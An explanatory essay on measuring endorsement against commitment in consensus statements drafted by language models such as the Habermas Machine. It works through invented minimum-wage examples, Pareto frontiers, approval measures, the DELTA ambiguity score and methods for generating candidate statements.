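# The trade-off between endorsement and specificity in generated consensus statements

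## What the curve shows

A consensus statement expresses a position that the members of a group can jointly approve. Human mediators have long written these statements, and in recent years researchers have also used large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to write them. The model takes each member's opinion on a question, such as whether to raise the minimum wage, and produces a paragraph that all of them might sign. Designers usually judge the paragraph by its endorsement, measured as the share of members who agree with it or as their average rating.

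Endorsement alone is a poor measure of a consensus statement. Almost everyone agrees that wages should be fair, but that doesn't settle what any wage should be. So it helps to also record commitment, which is how much a statement settles, measured by the actions or policies it clearly rules out. Each statement can be plotted as a dot by its endorsement and commitment, and the curve is the outer edge of the dots. It shows how much endorsement a group must give up to get a statement that settles more.

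### From opinions to one statement

The best-known system of this kind is the Habermas Machine, which a team at Google DeepMind built and named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of the system, mostly on groups of about five people in the UK. Each member had five minutes to write a private opinion on the question, and these opinions averaged 65 words. A language model the team had trained for this then drafted a batch of candidate statements from the opinions.

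The next component is a reward model, which predicts how much a given person will agree with a given statement. It takes one member's opinion and one candidate at a time, so a group of five with 16 candidates needs 80 predictions. To train the predecessor system's reward model, Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, had participants each rate six candidates on a seven-point scale. The researchers turned the ratings into pairwise comparisons, up to 15 per person, and trained the model to predict from the person's written opinion which statement in each pair that person preferred.

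The system then has to combine the predictions into one choice. Bakker and colleagues used a welfare function, a formula that turns everyone's predicted agreement into a single score for the group. With u_i as the predicted agreement of member i in a group of n, the formula is

W = [ (1/n) · Σ u_i^(1−α) ]^(1/(1−α))

where α sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied members. At α = 0 the formula is the plain average. As α grows without limit it becomes the score of whoever agrees least. (At α = 1 the geometric mean takes its place.) Suppose three members would give one candidate 7, 7 and 1, and another 5, 5 and 4. The average puts the divisive candidate ahead, 5.0 to 4.7, while the minimum puts the milder one ahead. In practice Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in people's ratings between the welfare functions they compared.

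The Habermas Machine uses a simulated election instead. It turns the predictions into a ranking of the candidates for each member, then picks the winner with a voting rule called the Schulze method. Averaging scores assumes that strength of feeling is comparable between people and gives them a reason to exaggerate; rankings avoid both problems. The Schulze method also prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, which matters when a model writes many similar drafts. As *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the system samples 16 drafts and keeps the simulated winner. It does this four times, then shows the four winners to the real members, who rank them in a second election. Members then write critiques of the winning statement, and the machine repeats the procedure to produce a revised one.

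The underlying method, best-of-n selection, generates n drafts, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its effect depends on what the drafts contain and what the score measures. Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned their drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality, but deliberately did not filter those statements by agreement, so that the drafts would keep a variety of stances. The push towards approval therefore came almost entirely from choosing among the drafts. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) also separates drafting from scoring, calling them generative queries (write a statement that suits these people) and discriminative queries (predict how much this person would like it).

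Other designs apply the push during drafting. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, build a statement one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and search for the text that scores best with the group's least satisfied member. A member's score for a text is the sum of the log-probabilities that a model of that member assigns to its tokens. A log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token cannot raise the sum. Unless the designers fix the length or correct for it, the score favours short texts regardless of their content.

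### The worry about bland statements

The selection step does not reward a statement for settling anything. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), who developed the Habermas Machine, warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that expanding the procedure to large groups and optimising for endorsement "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". They note that the machine's statements for small groups were informative, but that this may not hold for much larger and more varied populations. Group size is a concern because each specific clause gives somebody a reason to object, and a thousand people have more objections between them than five do.

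People who have run such processes report something similar. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, 2025) worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders and ranked statements partly by the lowest agreement rate on any side. They caution that people agree across a divide more easily on bland or abstract statements, and they want concreteness measured alongside agreement. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) asked students to draft minimum-wage and hiring policies that would win the most predicted support. One student concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". Under the study's scoring guide, a line like "the wage should be fair" may be popular and still score low on quality.

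None of these warnings and impressions establishes how large the effect is. Measuring it requires looking at endorsement and commitment together.

### Eight invented statements

Suppose a model has drafted eight candidate consensus statements for a group discussing the minimum wage. The statements and numbers in the table are invented. Endorsement is the share of the group that agrees with a statement. Commitment ranges from 0 to 1, and a statement that rules out nothing scores 0.

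| | Statement | Commitment | Endorsement | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wages should be fair | 0.05 | 0.94 | – |
| B | Keep up with living costs | 0.25 | 0.86 | – |
| C | Raise it | 0.35 | 0.62 | D, E |
| D | Index it to inflation yearly | 0.50 | 0.78 | – |
| E | Index it, with a lower rate for small firms | 0.65 | 0.70 | – |
| F | $20 for all | 0.60 | 0.41 | E, G |
| G | Two-thirds of regional median pay, phased in, with small-firm relief | 0.85 | 0.52 | – |
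| H | $30 next year | 0.80 | 0.18 | G |

Statement A is compatible with a rise, a freeze or abolition. D rules out a freeze in any year when prices go up. F fixes a figure but gives no date and no rule for later years, so its commitment score is slightly lower than E's.

One statement dominates another when it is at least as good on both axes and better on one. D dominates C because it has more commitment (0.50 against 0.35) and more people endorse it (78% against 62%), so a group that cares only about these two things has no reason to choose C over D. Neither A nor D dominates the other, because A has more endorsement and D has more commitment. The choice between them depends on what the group wants the statement for.

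The Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, consists here of A, B, D, E and G. If an organiser requires a commitment of at least 0.40, the highest endorsement available is D's 78%. Raising the requirement to 0.80 reduces that to G's 52%.

The slope is the change in endorsement per unit of added commitment. From D to E, endorsement falls by 0.08 while commitment rises by 0.15, a slope of about −0.53, so each extra tenth of commitment lowers endorsement by about five percentage points. For the other steps along the frontier, the drop per tenth is 4 points (A to B), 3.2 (B to D) and 9 (E to G). In this group, endorsement falls fairly slowly as statements become more specific, up to yearly indexing, and then steeply near a full formula.

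A frontier always slopes downward by construction. If E had matched D's endorsement, E would have dominated D, and D would have dropped off the frontier. The downward slope is therefore not evidence that specificity puts people off. Only the steepness is informative, and it depends on the units used to score commitment.

Ranking candidates by a weighted sum, endorsement plus some weight times commitment, loses options that the frontier keeps. B scores higher than A only if the weight is above 0.40, and higher than D only if the weight is below 0.32. No weight satisfies both, so B never ranks first, even though it is the best choice for anyone who needs 80% approval and wants as much commitment as that allows.

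Best-of-n selection on endorsement alone raises endorsement and lowers commitment among these eight drafts. A single draft drawn at random has an average endorsement of 0.63 and an average commitment of 0.51. Drawing two and keeping the more popular one changes the averages to 0.78 and 0.37, and drawing four changes them to 0.88 and 0.21. With all eight, the winner is A, at 0.94 and 0.05. The invented numbers guarantee this result. If the most popular draft had also been the most specific, the same procedure would have raised both averages.

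### Three ways for approval to rise

Suppose someone changes the system, for example by adding a better reward model or a round of critiques, and endorsement of the chosen statement rises by eight points. At least three things could explain the increase.

The choice may have moved to another point on the same frontier. If the old system returned D and the new one returns B, endorsement rises from 78% to 86% and commitment falls from 0.50 to 0.25. The group has gained endorsement by accepting a less specific statement, which it could have done at any time by picking a vaguer draft.

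The old statement may instead have been a bad one. If the old system returned C and the new one returns E, endorsement rises from 62% to 70%, again eight points, but commitment also rises, from 0.35 to 0.65. Both rise because the choice has moved from below the frontier onto it. This is a real improvement, although E was already among the drafts.

The last possibility is a statement that was not among the eight. A ninth candidate, N, might read "index it to inflation yearly, with six months' notice of each rise" and have commitment 0.55 and endorsement 0.86. Replacing D with N also adds eight points. N dominates both B and D, so the frontier moves outward and runs through A, N, E and G. The system has found a position that is both more specific and more widely acceptable than D, which is what people usually hope for when they talk about finding common ground.

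An evaluation that reports only "endorsement rose by eight points" is consistent with all three stories, because they differ in the statement's horizontal position on the plot, which the evaluation leaves out. Adding the starting and final approval levels does not help, since moving from D to B and moving from D to N both raise approval from 78% to 86%.

In practice, a rise in approval will often come partly from choosing a better statement for its level of commitment and partly from committing to less. Going from F to C, for example, raises approval by 21 points, from 41% to 62%. The best candidate at least as committed as F is E, at 70%, so F is 29 points short. The best candidate at least as committed as C is D, at 78%, so C is 16 points short. Narrowing the shortfall therefore accounts for 13 of the 21 points, and committing to less accounts for the other 8.

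Statements with similar approval can differ in quality and in how much they commit people to. In the study by Ravi and colleagues, some students could hear interviewees explain their views, while others saw only the spread of predicted support. Both groups ended at roughly 70–75% predicted support. The first group wrote statements with a higher composite quality score, 0.46 against 0.35, though the result was borderline (p = 0.053). Most of that gap came from acknowledging other perspectives. Specificity was nearly equal, 1.68 against 1.57 on a scale from 0 to 3, so the study shows similar support for different texts but not for different levels of commitment. The peacebuilders' joint demands provide a clearer contrast. Konya and colleagues report at least 90% agreement on every side both for an immediate ceasefire with the release of all hostages and for the recognition of both sides' trauma,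 although the ceasefire demand rules out much more.

A more refined measure of approval would not solve the problem. Chooi and colleagues argue that "common ground" is not well defined for voting rules, and they propose a test that protects minorities. Roughly speaking, 30% of the members can block a statement if they all prefer more than 70% of the alternatives to it. This test is stricter than majority support, but it still uses only people's rankings, so if every member ranked "wages should be fair" first, that statement would pass.

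Chooi and colleagues also ask whether 16 sampled drafts, and then four finalists, are enough to find common ground. The same doubt applies to any frontier drawn from a finite batch of drafts. The model may have been able to produce N all along. If so, until someone drafts N, the curve through A, B, D, E and G understates what the group could have agreed on.

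## Choosing measures of endorsement and commitment

The eight minimum-wage statements had invented scores, but real statements have to be scored, and the choice of measure can change which of them are on the frontier.

### Five ways to count approval

Most of the human data come from a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Tessler and colleagues, for instance, asked "do you personally agree with this statement?" and collected quality ratings separately. Researchers must then combine a group's ratings into one number, which they can do in several ways.

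Suppose ten people rate two statements about the minimum wage. Beforehand, five (camp A) favoured a rise and five (camp B) opposed one. The ratings are invented.

| | Camp A | Camp B |
|---|---|---|
| Statement P | 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 | 6, 5, 5, 2, 2 |
| Statement Q | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 4 |

| Measure | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rating | **5.3** | 4.9 |
| Share who at least somewhat agree (5 or more) | 80% | **90%** |
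| Lowest member's rating | 2 | **4** |
| Bridging score (lower of the two camps' agreement rates) | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| Share who strongly agree (7) | **30%** | 0% |

P has the best mean rating because high ratings from its enthusiasts offset low ratings from its two opponents. The mean also treats the step from 4 (neutral) to 5 (agreement) as equal to the step from 6 to 7. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that the median suits such a scale better, and report that it led them to the same main conclusions.

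Counting the people who at least somewhat agree avoids the spacing problem, since the count depends only on whether each rating reaches "somewhat agree". Bakker and colleagues used a strict version they called unanimous support, which requires every member to at least somewhat agree. Their best model produced a statement with unanimous support in 40.8% of the rounds where the group started out divided.

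Scoring a statement by its lowest rating protects the least satisfied member, but it makes the score depend on one person's answer. If the last member of camp B had given Q a 1 instead of a 4, Q would have fallen below P on this measure, while its 90% agreement and its bridging score would not have changed. That may be tolerable in a group of five, but in a group of a thousand somebody will nearly always pick 1, so the measure no longer distinguishes between statements.

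Bridging scores are designed for large groups with known camps. Pol.is, an online platform where participants vote on one another's short statements, sorts people into camps by their voting patterns. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, take the agreement rates p_A and p_B in two such camps and use min(p_A, p_B). Pol.is itself multiplies the two rates, which can reverse a ranking. A statement with 70% agreement in both camps ranks above one with 60% and 90% by the minimum, but below it by the product (0.49 against 0.54). A third formula, p_A·p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B), gives 0.82 to a statement that only 10% of each camp supports, because it counts shared rejection as much as shared approval. In Dong and colleagues' data, the three scores mostly rose and fell together. The minimum is still the easiest to defend, since nobody can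 raise it by pleasing only the camp that already agrees. It is too coarse for small groups, though, because the agreement rate in a camp of two people can only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

A measure of endorsement also needs a rule for people who don't answer. Dong and colleagues leave out anyone who passed on a statement and estimate each group's rate as (agrees + 1)/(agrees + disagrees + 2). If 30 people agree, 10 disagree and 60 pass, the rate is 0.74, although fewer than a third of those who saw the statement backed it. Such rules can change the result substantially. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports how often 100 human groups reached full consensus. The rate was 24% by the dataset's own running record of each member's position, 52% by the answers people actually submitted, and 57% when only members who had posted a message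 counted.

Results should report strong agreement separately. Nobody in the example strongly agrees with Q, and a group that will need volunteers or money to carry out its statement may care about that more than about the 90%. In Dong and colleagues' data, strong agreement also fell more than any other response as statements became more ambiguous, so a measure that combines it with "somewhat agree" could miss the main drawback of vagueness.

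### Real and predicted ratings

All five measures can be computed from what people said or from what a model predicts they would say. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) distinguishes between systems that ask participants how much they support each statement and systems that infer their support, as the Habermas Machine does when it picks its finalist statements.

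A reward model's predictions are fine for choosing a statement, but they tend to overstate how popular the chosen statement is. Suppose 16 drafts are equally popular and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The draft with the highest prediction will look about nine points more popular than it is, because it is the draft with the largest upward error. This bias grows as the system samples more drafts. Measuring the chosen statement's popularity therefore requires ratings from real people, collected after selection.

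Two ways of predicting endorsement can also give different results. Blair and Larson score statements by egalitarian perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a statement is under a language model simulating the group member it suits least. They had a Habermas-style system choose among 1 to 50 candidates by simulated votes and found no clear improvement on this score, which was 15.54 with one candidate and 15.55 with fifty (lower is better). The experiment included no human ratings, so it can't show whether the simulated votes or the perplexity scores were the more accurate measure of approval.

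An experiment by Bakker and colleagues makes human ratings more credible as a measure of endorsement. They sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the model's input without telling anyone. The excluded members rated the resulting statements 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale than the included members did. This suggests that agreement ratings reflect whether a statement accommodates the rater's own opinion, not only whether it reads well.

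### Weak statements and ambiguous ones

On the commitment axis, a statement can settle little because it is weak or because it is ambiguous. "Pay at least $1 an hour" is weak because it permits nearly all wages, though everyone can tell which ones. "Pay a fair wage" is ambiguous because a union organiser may think it rules out $13 an hour while a café owner thinks $13 is fair.

The $1 floor and the fair wage could both win almost everyone's approval, but the approval would mean different things. People accept the $1 floor because they give up nothing by agreeing to it. They accept the fair wage because each of them has a different figure in mind, so they will disagree when somebody has to set the pay. A weak statement like the first needs more content, while an ambiguous one like the second needs a definition.

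A statement's wording is a poor guide to whether people will agree on what it requires. One of Dong and colleagues' examples requires all new commercial developments to reach net-zero carbon emissions from the date of completion. It reads like regulation, but it leaves unclear whether a developer can comply by buying forest offsets abroad, or whether a building with shops below and flats above counts as commercial. Their contrasting example raises the state pension age from 66 to 68 from 2028, with no exceptions, so people will agree about who can retire even if they hate the policy.

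### Counting what a statement rules out

Measuring content by exclusion is an old idea. *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (Carnap and Bar-Hillel, 1952) identifies the content of a sentence with the possible states of the world it excludes. Its running example is a census of three people that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. Each person can be one of four types, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible results. "The first person is female" excludes 32 of them, and "The first is a young man and the second a young woman" excludes 60.

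They offered two ways to turn this into a quantity. With m as the share of possible states that a sentence leaves open,

cont = 1 − m

inf = −log₂ m

and inf comes out in bits. The sentence about the first person has a cont of 0.5 and an inf of 1 bit. The longer sentence has a cont of 0.94 and an inf of 4 bits.

For consensus statements, a list of concrete cases can replace the census results. A case is an action or policy somebody might propose, such as a $15 minimum wage with an exemption for apprentices. If a statement permits 12 of 60 cases, its commitment is −log₂(12/60) = 2.32 bits. A statement that permits all 60 scores zero, and halving the number of permitted cases adds one bit.

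Cont and inf always rank statements in the same order, so the same statements lie on the frontier, but the two measures space them differently, which changes the frontier's slope. The argument for inf, which is measured in bits, is that its values add up across independent conditions. Suppose a wage floor permits a quarter of the cases (2 bits) and an unrelated phase-in rule permits half (1 bit). Together they permit an eighth, which is 3 bits. The phase-in rule has a cont of 0.5 alone, but adds only 0.125 when it follows the wage floor. Carnap and Bar-Hillel found that each fact in a series of unrelated facts adds half as much cont as the one before, and they introduced inf because that seemed wrong.

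When clauses interact, a statement can be much more specific than the sum of their separate scores. In a set of 60 cases that differ only in the hourly wage, "at least $15" might permit 31 and "at most $15" might permit 30, which is about one bit each. Together they permit a single case, which is 5.9 bits. A drafter who combines two mild concessions can therefore end up with a very specific statement, and can detect this only by counting the cases that the whole text permits.

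The formula assigns infinite inf to a self-contradictory statement, because such a statement permits no case. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this, remarking that such a sentence "is too informative to be true." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) treats it as a paradox and describes Luciano Floridi's proposal to count only true content as information. That doesn't help here, because a proposal about wages is neither true nor false. A simpler remedy is to discard any statement that permits no case. The problem can arise in practice, because a statement generated to please everybody can promise both a wage rise and a wage freeze.

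The count also assumes that people agree on which cases a statement permits. For "pay a fair wage" they don't.

### The DELTA score

Dong and colleagues built DELTA (Divergence Evaluation of Linguistic Text Ambiguity) to measure this disagreement. It needs a set of statements (which they call policies), a set of cases and a panel of raters. For every policy and case, each rater answers two yes-or-no questions: does the policy permit this, and does the policy prohibit it?

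Two questions may look redundant, but people don't always give opposite answers. Dong and colleagues imagine a rule that students cannot use AI for their homework, and a student who uses AI to quiz herself. The rule doesn't prohibit that, and it doesn't exactly permit it either. So they average the answers. With q = 1 for "yes, permitted" and q′ = 1 for "yes, prohibited", a rater's judgment is

x = (q + (1 − q′)) / 2

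which is 1 for a clear permission, 0 for a clear prohibition and 0.5 when the two answers don't fit together.

Suppose four raters consider whether "pay a fair wage" allows a café to pay $13 an hour:

| Rater | Permitted? | Prohibited? | x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| 2 | yes | no | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | 0.5 |
| 4 | no | yes | 0 |

The mean judgment x̄ is 0.625. If each x is the chance that a rater would rule in favour, two verdicts drawn independently from the panel conflict with probability 2x̄(1 − x̄), here 0.47. That can never exceed one half, so Dong and colleagues double it to get a scale from 0 to 1:

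d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

For the café, d = 0.94. The DELTA score is the average of d over all the cases. Suppose all four raters think a fair wage prohibits $3 an hour (d = 0), and three of them think it permits $25 while the fourth can't say (d = 0.44). The statement's score over these two cases and the café is then 0.46.

The disagreement on each case is the sum of a within-rater part and a between-rater part. The within-rater part is four times the average of x(1 − x) and comes entirely from raters who couldn't decide. The between-rater part is four times the variance of x across the panel. For the café, rater 3's indecision contributes 0.25 and the differences between raters contribute 0.69. A large between-rater part is more worrying than a large within-rater part, because readers feel sure what the consensus statement means but interpret it differently, so they may be endorsing different policies.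 When the within-rater part is large, readers can't tell what follows from the text, but they may notice this before they sign.

DELTA measures only part of commitment. "Pay at least $1 an hour" and "pay at least $20 an hour" both score close to 0, since raters can easily apply either. The score also doesn't distinguish a statement that is irrelevant to a case from one that is ambiguous about it. If every rater answers "no" to both questions because the statement has nothing to do with the case, every x is 0.5 and d reaches its maximum of 1.

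### How far to trust it

Collecting enough human judgments is slow, so Dong and colleagues also simulate them in a version called LLM-DELTA. One language model takes pairs of statements and tries to invent cases that comply with one and violate the other. It also invents 30 stakeholders in opposed pairs, and a second, lighter model answers the two questions in each stakeholder's role. They turned off the second model's step-by-step reasoning because it tends to collapse the spread of answers that the score depends on.

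To test the simulation, Dong and colleagues wrote 20 university speech policies, ranging from a version of the legal test for incitement to "The university affirms its commitment to truth," and paraphrased 20 real campus controversies as cases. Thirty Americans, evenly divided among Democrats, Republicans and independents, judged each policy. The Spearman rank correlation between the simulated and human scores was 0.48, which usually means that about two in three pairs of policies come out in the same order. That is useful for describing a large set of statements, but too loose to decide which of two neighbouring dots is more ambiguous. The test also covers only one topic, and they did not check the simulated scores against human ones for the Pol.is or Habermas Machine statements.

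Simpler alternatives did worse on the same 20 policies. One used a dictionary of some 40,000 words that people had rated from abstract to concrete, but the average concreteness of a policy's words had little relation to human disagreement. This isn't surprising, since "pay what a decent boss would pay a waiter" uses concrete words without settling how much to pay. Language models' ratings of each policy's ambiguity from 1 to 7 correlated weakly with human disagreement. Asking the models to imagine how much different people would disagree about applying a policy also worked poorly, even with a long explanation of the idea and worked examples.

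In a second test, the ratings disagreed more sharply. Dong and colleagues based 20 policies on the 1999 Australian referendum on becoming a republic. Ten sounded vague, but the two groups of simulated raters read them alike. The other ten sounded concrete but depended on a term that the groups understood differently. LLM-DELTA ranked the ten policies that the groups read alike as the ten least ambiguous, while the direct ratings put the 20 in nearly the reverse order. This proves that how precise a policy sounds can differ from how consistently it is applied, and that a language model's rating based on the text alone may miss the difference. The test doesn't show how often that happens, because Dong and colleagues built the set to produce this result, and they concede that someone could build another set to make LLM-DELTA fail.

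Rubrics designed for one domain can work. Dong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Andy Hall and Elliot Paschal, in which a hand-built clarity rubric predicted which prediction-market contracts would end in dispute. Given one disputed and one undisputed contract, the disputed one would get the lower clarity score about 75% of the time. Predicting disputes is better evidence for a rubric than agreement with other ratings, because a dispute is a real consequence of ambiguity. But a contract rubric won't transfer to a statement on asylum policy, and a general one, such as the 0-to-3 specificity score in the *Agora* study, depends more on the scorer's impression.

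Length is the easiest proxy for specificity to compute, but a longer statement may contain more conditions, more hedging, or both, and a word count can't distinguish them.

### What spoils the plot

Two good measures can still mislead when combined, most commonly because the same people score both. Somebody who likes a statement is likely to find it clear and well argued, and Bakker and colleagues warn of a similar confusion between agreement and quality. Specific statements would then look popular partly because raters judge the statements they like to be more specific. Any random error that a rater carries into both scores distorts the slope in the same way. Tessler and colleagues avoided some of this problem by having 155 outsiders judge how clear and informative the statements were.

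Outsiders create a different problem if they read the words differently from the group. Trade unionists, for example, may know exactly what they mean by a living wage when outsiders don't. The readers should therefore be different individuals from the same population as the members, and they should interpret the text without judging its merits. Dong and colleagues told their human raters to apply each policy as written, like a referee. The simulated raters worked "from their own point of view", which makes it more likely that their opinions of the policy will affect their ratings. One simulated rater for a question about British prisons was also from outside Britain, a 67-year-old homeowner in Oakland County, Michigan.

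Length can affect measures of both endorsement and commitment. In the Habermas Machine study, the machine's statements averaged 126 words and the human mediators' averaged 105, and length influenced the endorsement ratings, the quality ratings and the rankings. If longer statements are both better liked and more specific, a plot of endorsement against commitment could hide a real trade-off. Tessler and colleagues found that the machine's advantage in endorsement remained after they corrected for length. Any plot of the two measures should apply the same correction or use candidates written to a fixed length.

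Scores are also comparable only within one set of cases and raters. A DELTA score of 0.4 need not mean the same degree of ambiguity on childcare as on prisons, which is why Dong and colleagues converted scores to ranks within each question before pooling eight questions from the Habermas Machine data. Scores in bits have the same limitation. Adding 60 absurd cases to an original 60 would raise every statement's score if every statement ruled them out. A statement that permitted 12 of the original 60 would now permit 12 of 120 and gain exactly one bit. When the cases come from pairs of candidate statements, as they do in LLM-DELTA, a new candidate can change the list of cases and shift the scores of all the earlier candidates. The list therefore has to be final before anyone scores the first candidate.

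The remaining problem is that a statement can be specific and popular but irrelevant to what people disagree about. *Probably Approximately Consensus* (Blair, Armstrong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a discussion about AI in which everybody approves of the claim that most progress historically came from academia. That claim doesn't resolve any of the questions people came to argue about. Agreement on whether companies should release their models openly would matter more, even with less support.

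Blair and colleagues' remedy is to weight agreement by how often an issue comes up. If k of n people approve a position, its net agreement is 2k − n. Suppose 98 of 100 people approve the claim about academia, but only 1% of the discussion concerns it. Its net agreement is 96, so it contributes 0.96. A position on open release with 65 approvals has a net agreement of 30, but if 20% of the discussion concerns it, it contributes 6. Blair and colleagues place opinions on a single line and look for the stretch with the highest total. So far they have tried this only on synthetic data. Frequency is also an imperfect measure of importance, since an organised faction can post the same point many times.

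The exclusion measure can accommodate this idea because it doesn't require all cases to count equally. If the cases come from the issues members raised in their own opinions, weighted by how many members raised each issue, then a statement scores for commitment only when it settles something the group was arguing about. A detailed rule about the type size of minimum-wage posters would score zero, because it would exclude none of the cases about pay. If the cases came from the candidate statements instead, they would include cases about posters, and the rule would score for deciding them. Counting each member once per issue prevents repeated posts from increasing an issue's weight.

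### A recommended pair

The best default measure of endorsement is the share of actual members who at least somewhat agree with the statement, based on ratings collected after the system has selected it. This share is easy to interpret, doesn't depend on the spacing of the scale, and can't be decided by one extreme answer. Where there are two known camps with a few dozen people in each, the lower of the two camps' shares is better, since a large majority can't hide a minority's rejection. The share who strongly agree should be reported as well.

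For commitment, the best choice is the exclusion measure in bits, computed from the two DELTA questions by a separate panel of readers. A case counts as clearly ruled out if the readers' average judgment x̄ is 0.2 or lower, as clearly permitted if it is 0.8 or higher, and as contested in between. (The cut-offs are a matter of judgment, and it makes sense to try others.) The commitment score is then

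−log₂(share of cases not clearly ruled out)

so that contested cases earn nothing. Invented counts for 60 equally weighted cases show how this treats the earlier examples:

| Statement | Clearly permitted | Contested | Clearly ruled out | Commitment (bits) | If contested cases counted as ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least $1 an hour | 57 | 0 | 3 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| A fair wage | 12 | 42 | 6 | 0.15 | 2.32 |
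| At least $15 an hour | 12 | 0 | 48 | 2.32 | 2.32 |

The $1 floor and the fair wage both score near zero, as they should, but the last column distinguishes them. The $1 floor is weak on any reading, while "a fair wage" could commit the group to as much as the $15 floor does if everyone came to accept its strictest reading. The DELTA score needs no further answers from raters and works well for colouring the dots. Its between-rater part marks the statements that people may be endorsing for incompatible reasons.

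Human readers are affordable for this. Dong and colleagues paid each participant $6 to judge two policies on 20 cases, so 30 readers for each of 20 policies cost about $1,800 in payments. Because the correlation between simulated and human scores was 0.48, that money is better spent on human readers than on more simulated raters, at least for the few statements on or near the frontier.

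## Producing candidate statements that cover the range

A frontier describes a pool of candidates rather than a topic, as the undrafted ninth statement, N, showed. Missing statements can also distort the frontier's slope. Without G, the frontier of the invented minimum-wage pool would include H ("$30 next year", which 18% endorse), because no remaining statement dominates it. Endorsement falls by about 35 points per tenth of commitment between E and H, compared with 9 between E and G. An organiser looking at that plot would conclude that the group rejects anything more specific than E, even though the slope is steep because the pool lacks a good specific statement.

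The veto test that Chooi and colleagues propose also depends on the pool. It draws alternatives at random from a distribution, such as a model's output for a given prompt, so changing the prompt can change which statements pass. In their experiments, they draw a random voter's characteristics and ask the model to write from that person's perspective, which probably produces more varied drafts than asking directly for common ground.

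Ordinary sampling, meaning repeated drafts from one prompt, tends to produce very few specific statements. A request for common ground among five people who disagree steers the model away from any figure that one of them has rejected. If 2% of drafts have more than three bits of commitment, a batch of 16 has a 28% chance of containing at least one, and collecting ten takes about 500 drafts.

Ten may still be too few, because there are many more ways to be specific than to be vague. If a complete policy consists of a wage, a start date, a rule for later rises, an exemption and an enforcement body, with five options for each, there are 3,125 possible policies, of which perhaps a handful are popular. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, point out that the chance of hitting the best solution at random usually falls exponentially as the number of dimensions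 grows. A sampled frontier is therefore likely to look too steep at its specific end, because the best vague statements are being compared with average specific ones.

### Asking for a level

The easiest remedy is to ask for specific statements. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, and its drafting prompt calls for a statement that is "specific and actionable". Covering the range takes several prompts. The first might call for a statement that settles only whether the wage should rise, the second for a figure, and the third for a figure, a date and any exemptions. Listing the questions to settle is better than requesting "commitment 7 out of 10", because a reader can check whether the draft settles them.

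Naming the target in the prompt works well when the targets are categories. Bradley, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, had GPT-4 write 200 poems and added up the best quality rating, out of 10, in each of 25 combinations of genre and tone. Poems written without a target scored 76. Prompts that named a random genre and tone each time did about as well as the most elaborate search they tried.

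It is harder to get a model to write at a chosen degree of specificity. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) asked Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, to make factual claims less specific until they reached a stated likelihood of being true. The model often only replaced names with "someone" or "something". It removed too much detail when the required likelihood was low and too little when it was high. Larger and newer models may well do better, but prompting for a level doesn't guarantee it, so each draft has to be plotted by its measured commitment.

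*Habermolt* also instructs its voting agents to "Rank vague statements LOW." This may produce better winning statements, but it means the rankings can't be used to measure endorsement, because they mix approval with specificity.

### Ladders

A ladder is a series of statements in which each adds a clause to the one before. This one has invented scores, based on 60 cases:

| Step | Text (each step keeps the earlier clauses) | Cases permitted | Commitment (bits) | Endorsement |
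|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The main minimum wage should go up | 40 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| 2 | … to at least $15 an hour | 24 | 1.32 | 0.61 |
| 3 | … within two years | 15 | 2.00 | 0.56 |
| 4 | … and then rise with inflation every year | 6 | 3.32 | 0.55 |
| 5 | … with a lower rate for firms with fewer than ten staff | 3 | 4.32 | 0.66 |

Step 3 permits every case that step 4 permits, so commitment can only rise down the table. A drafter can instead start from step 5 and delete clauses. Because position and tone stay roughly constant, ladders can also serve as randomised edits for estimating the slope.

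The steps of a single ladder differ in how much they commit to, but they all take the same position. Anyone who opposes a rise will reject all five steps, so a pool needs ladders from several starting points, including "the minimum wage should not rise faster than prices". The order of the four added clauses also matters. There are 24 possible orders, and moving the small-firm rate up to step 2 might make the middle of the ladder much more popular. Six ladders of five steps give 30 statements, which take little effort to generate. Most of the work is checking that each step contains the one before.

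Jiang and colleagues automated something similar for factual claims. They had Llama 3 8B answer each question 100 times, and GPT-4o grouped the answers by meaning. They started with the most frequent answer and added the others in order of closeness, forming a series of nested sets. If the most common answer to "When did Brexit happen?" is 2020, 2019 is added before 2016, even if 2016 came up more often than 2019. GPT-4o then described each set in a single claim. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the claims broadened from "Kiev" to a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to one anywhere in Ukraine.

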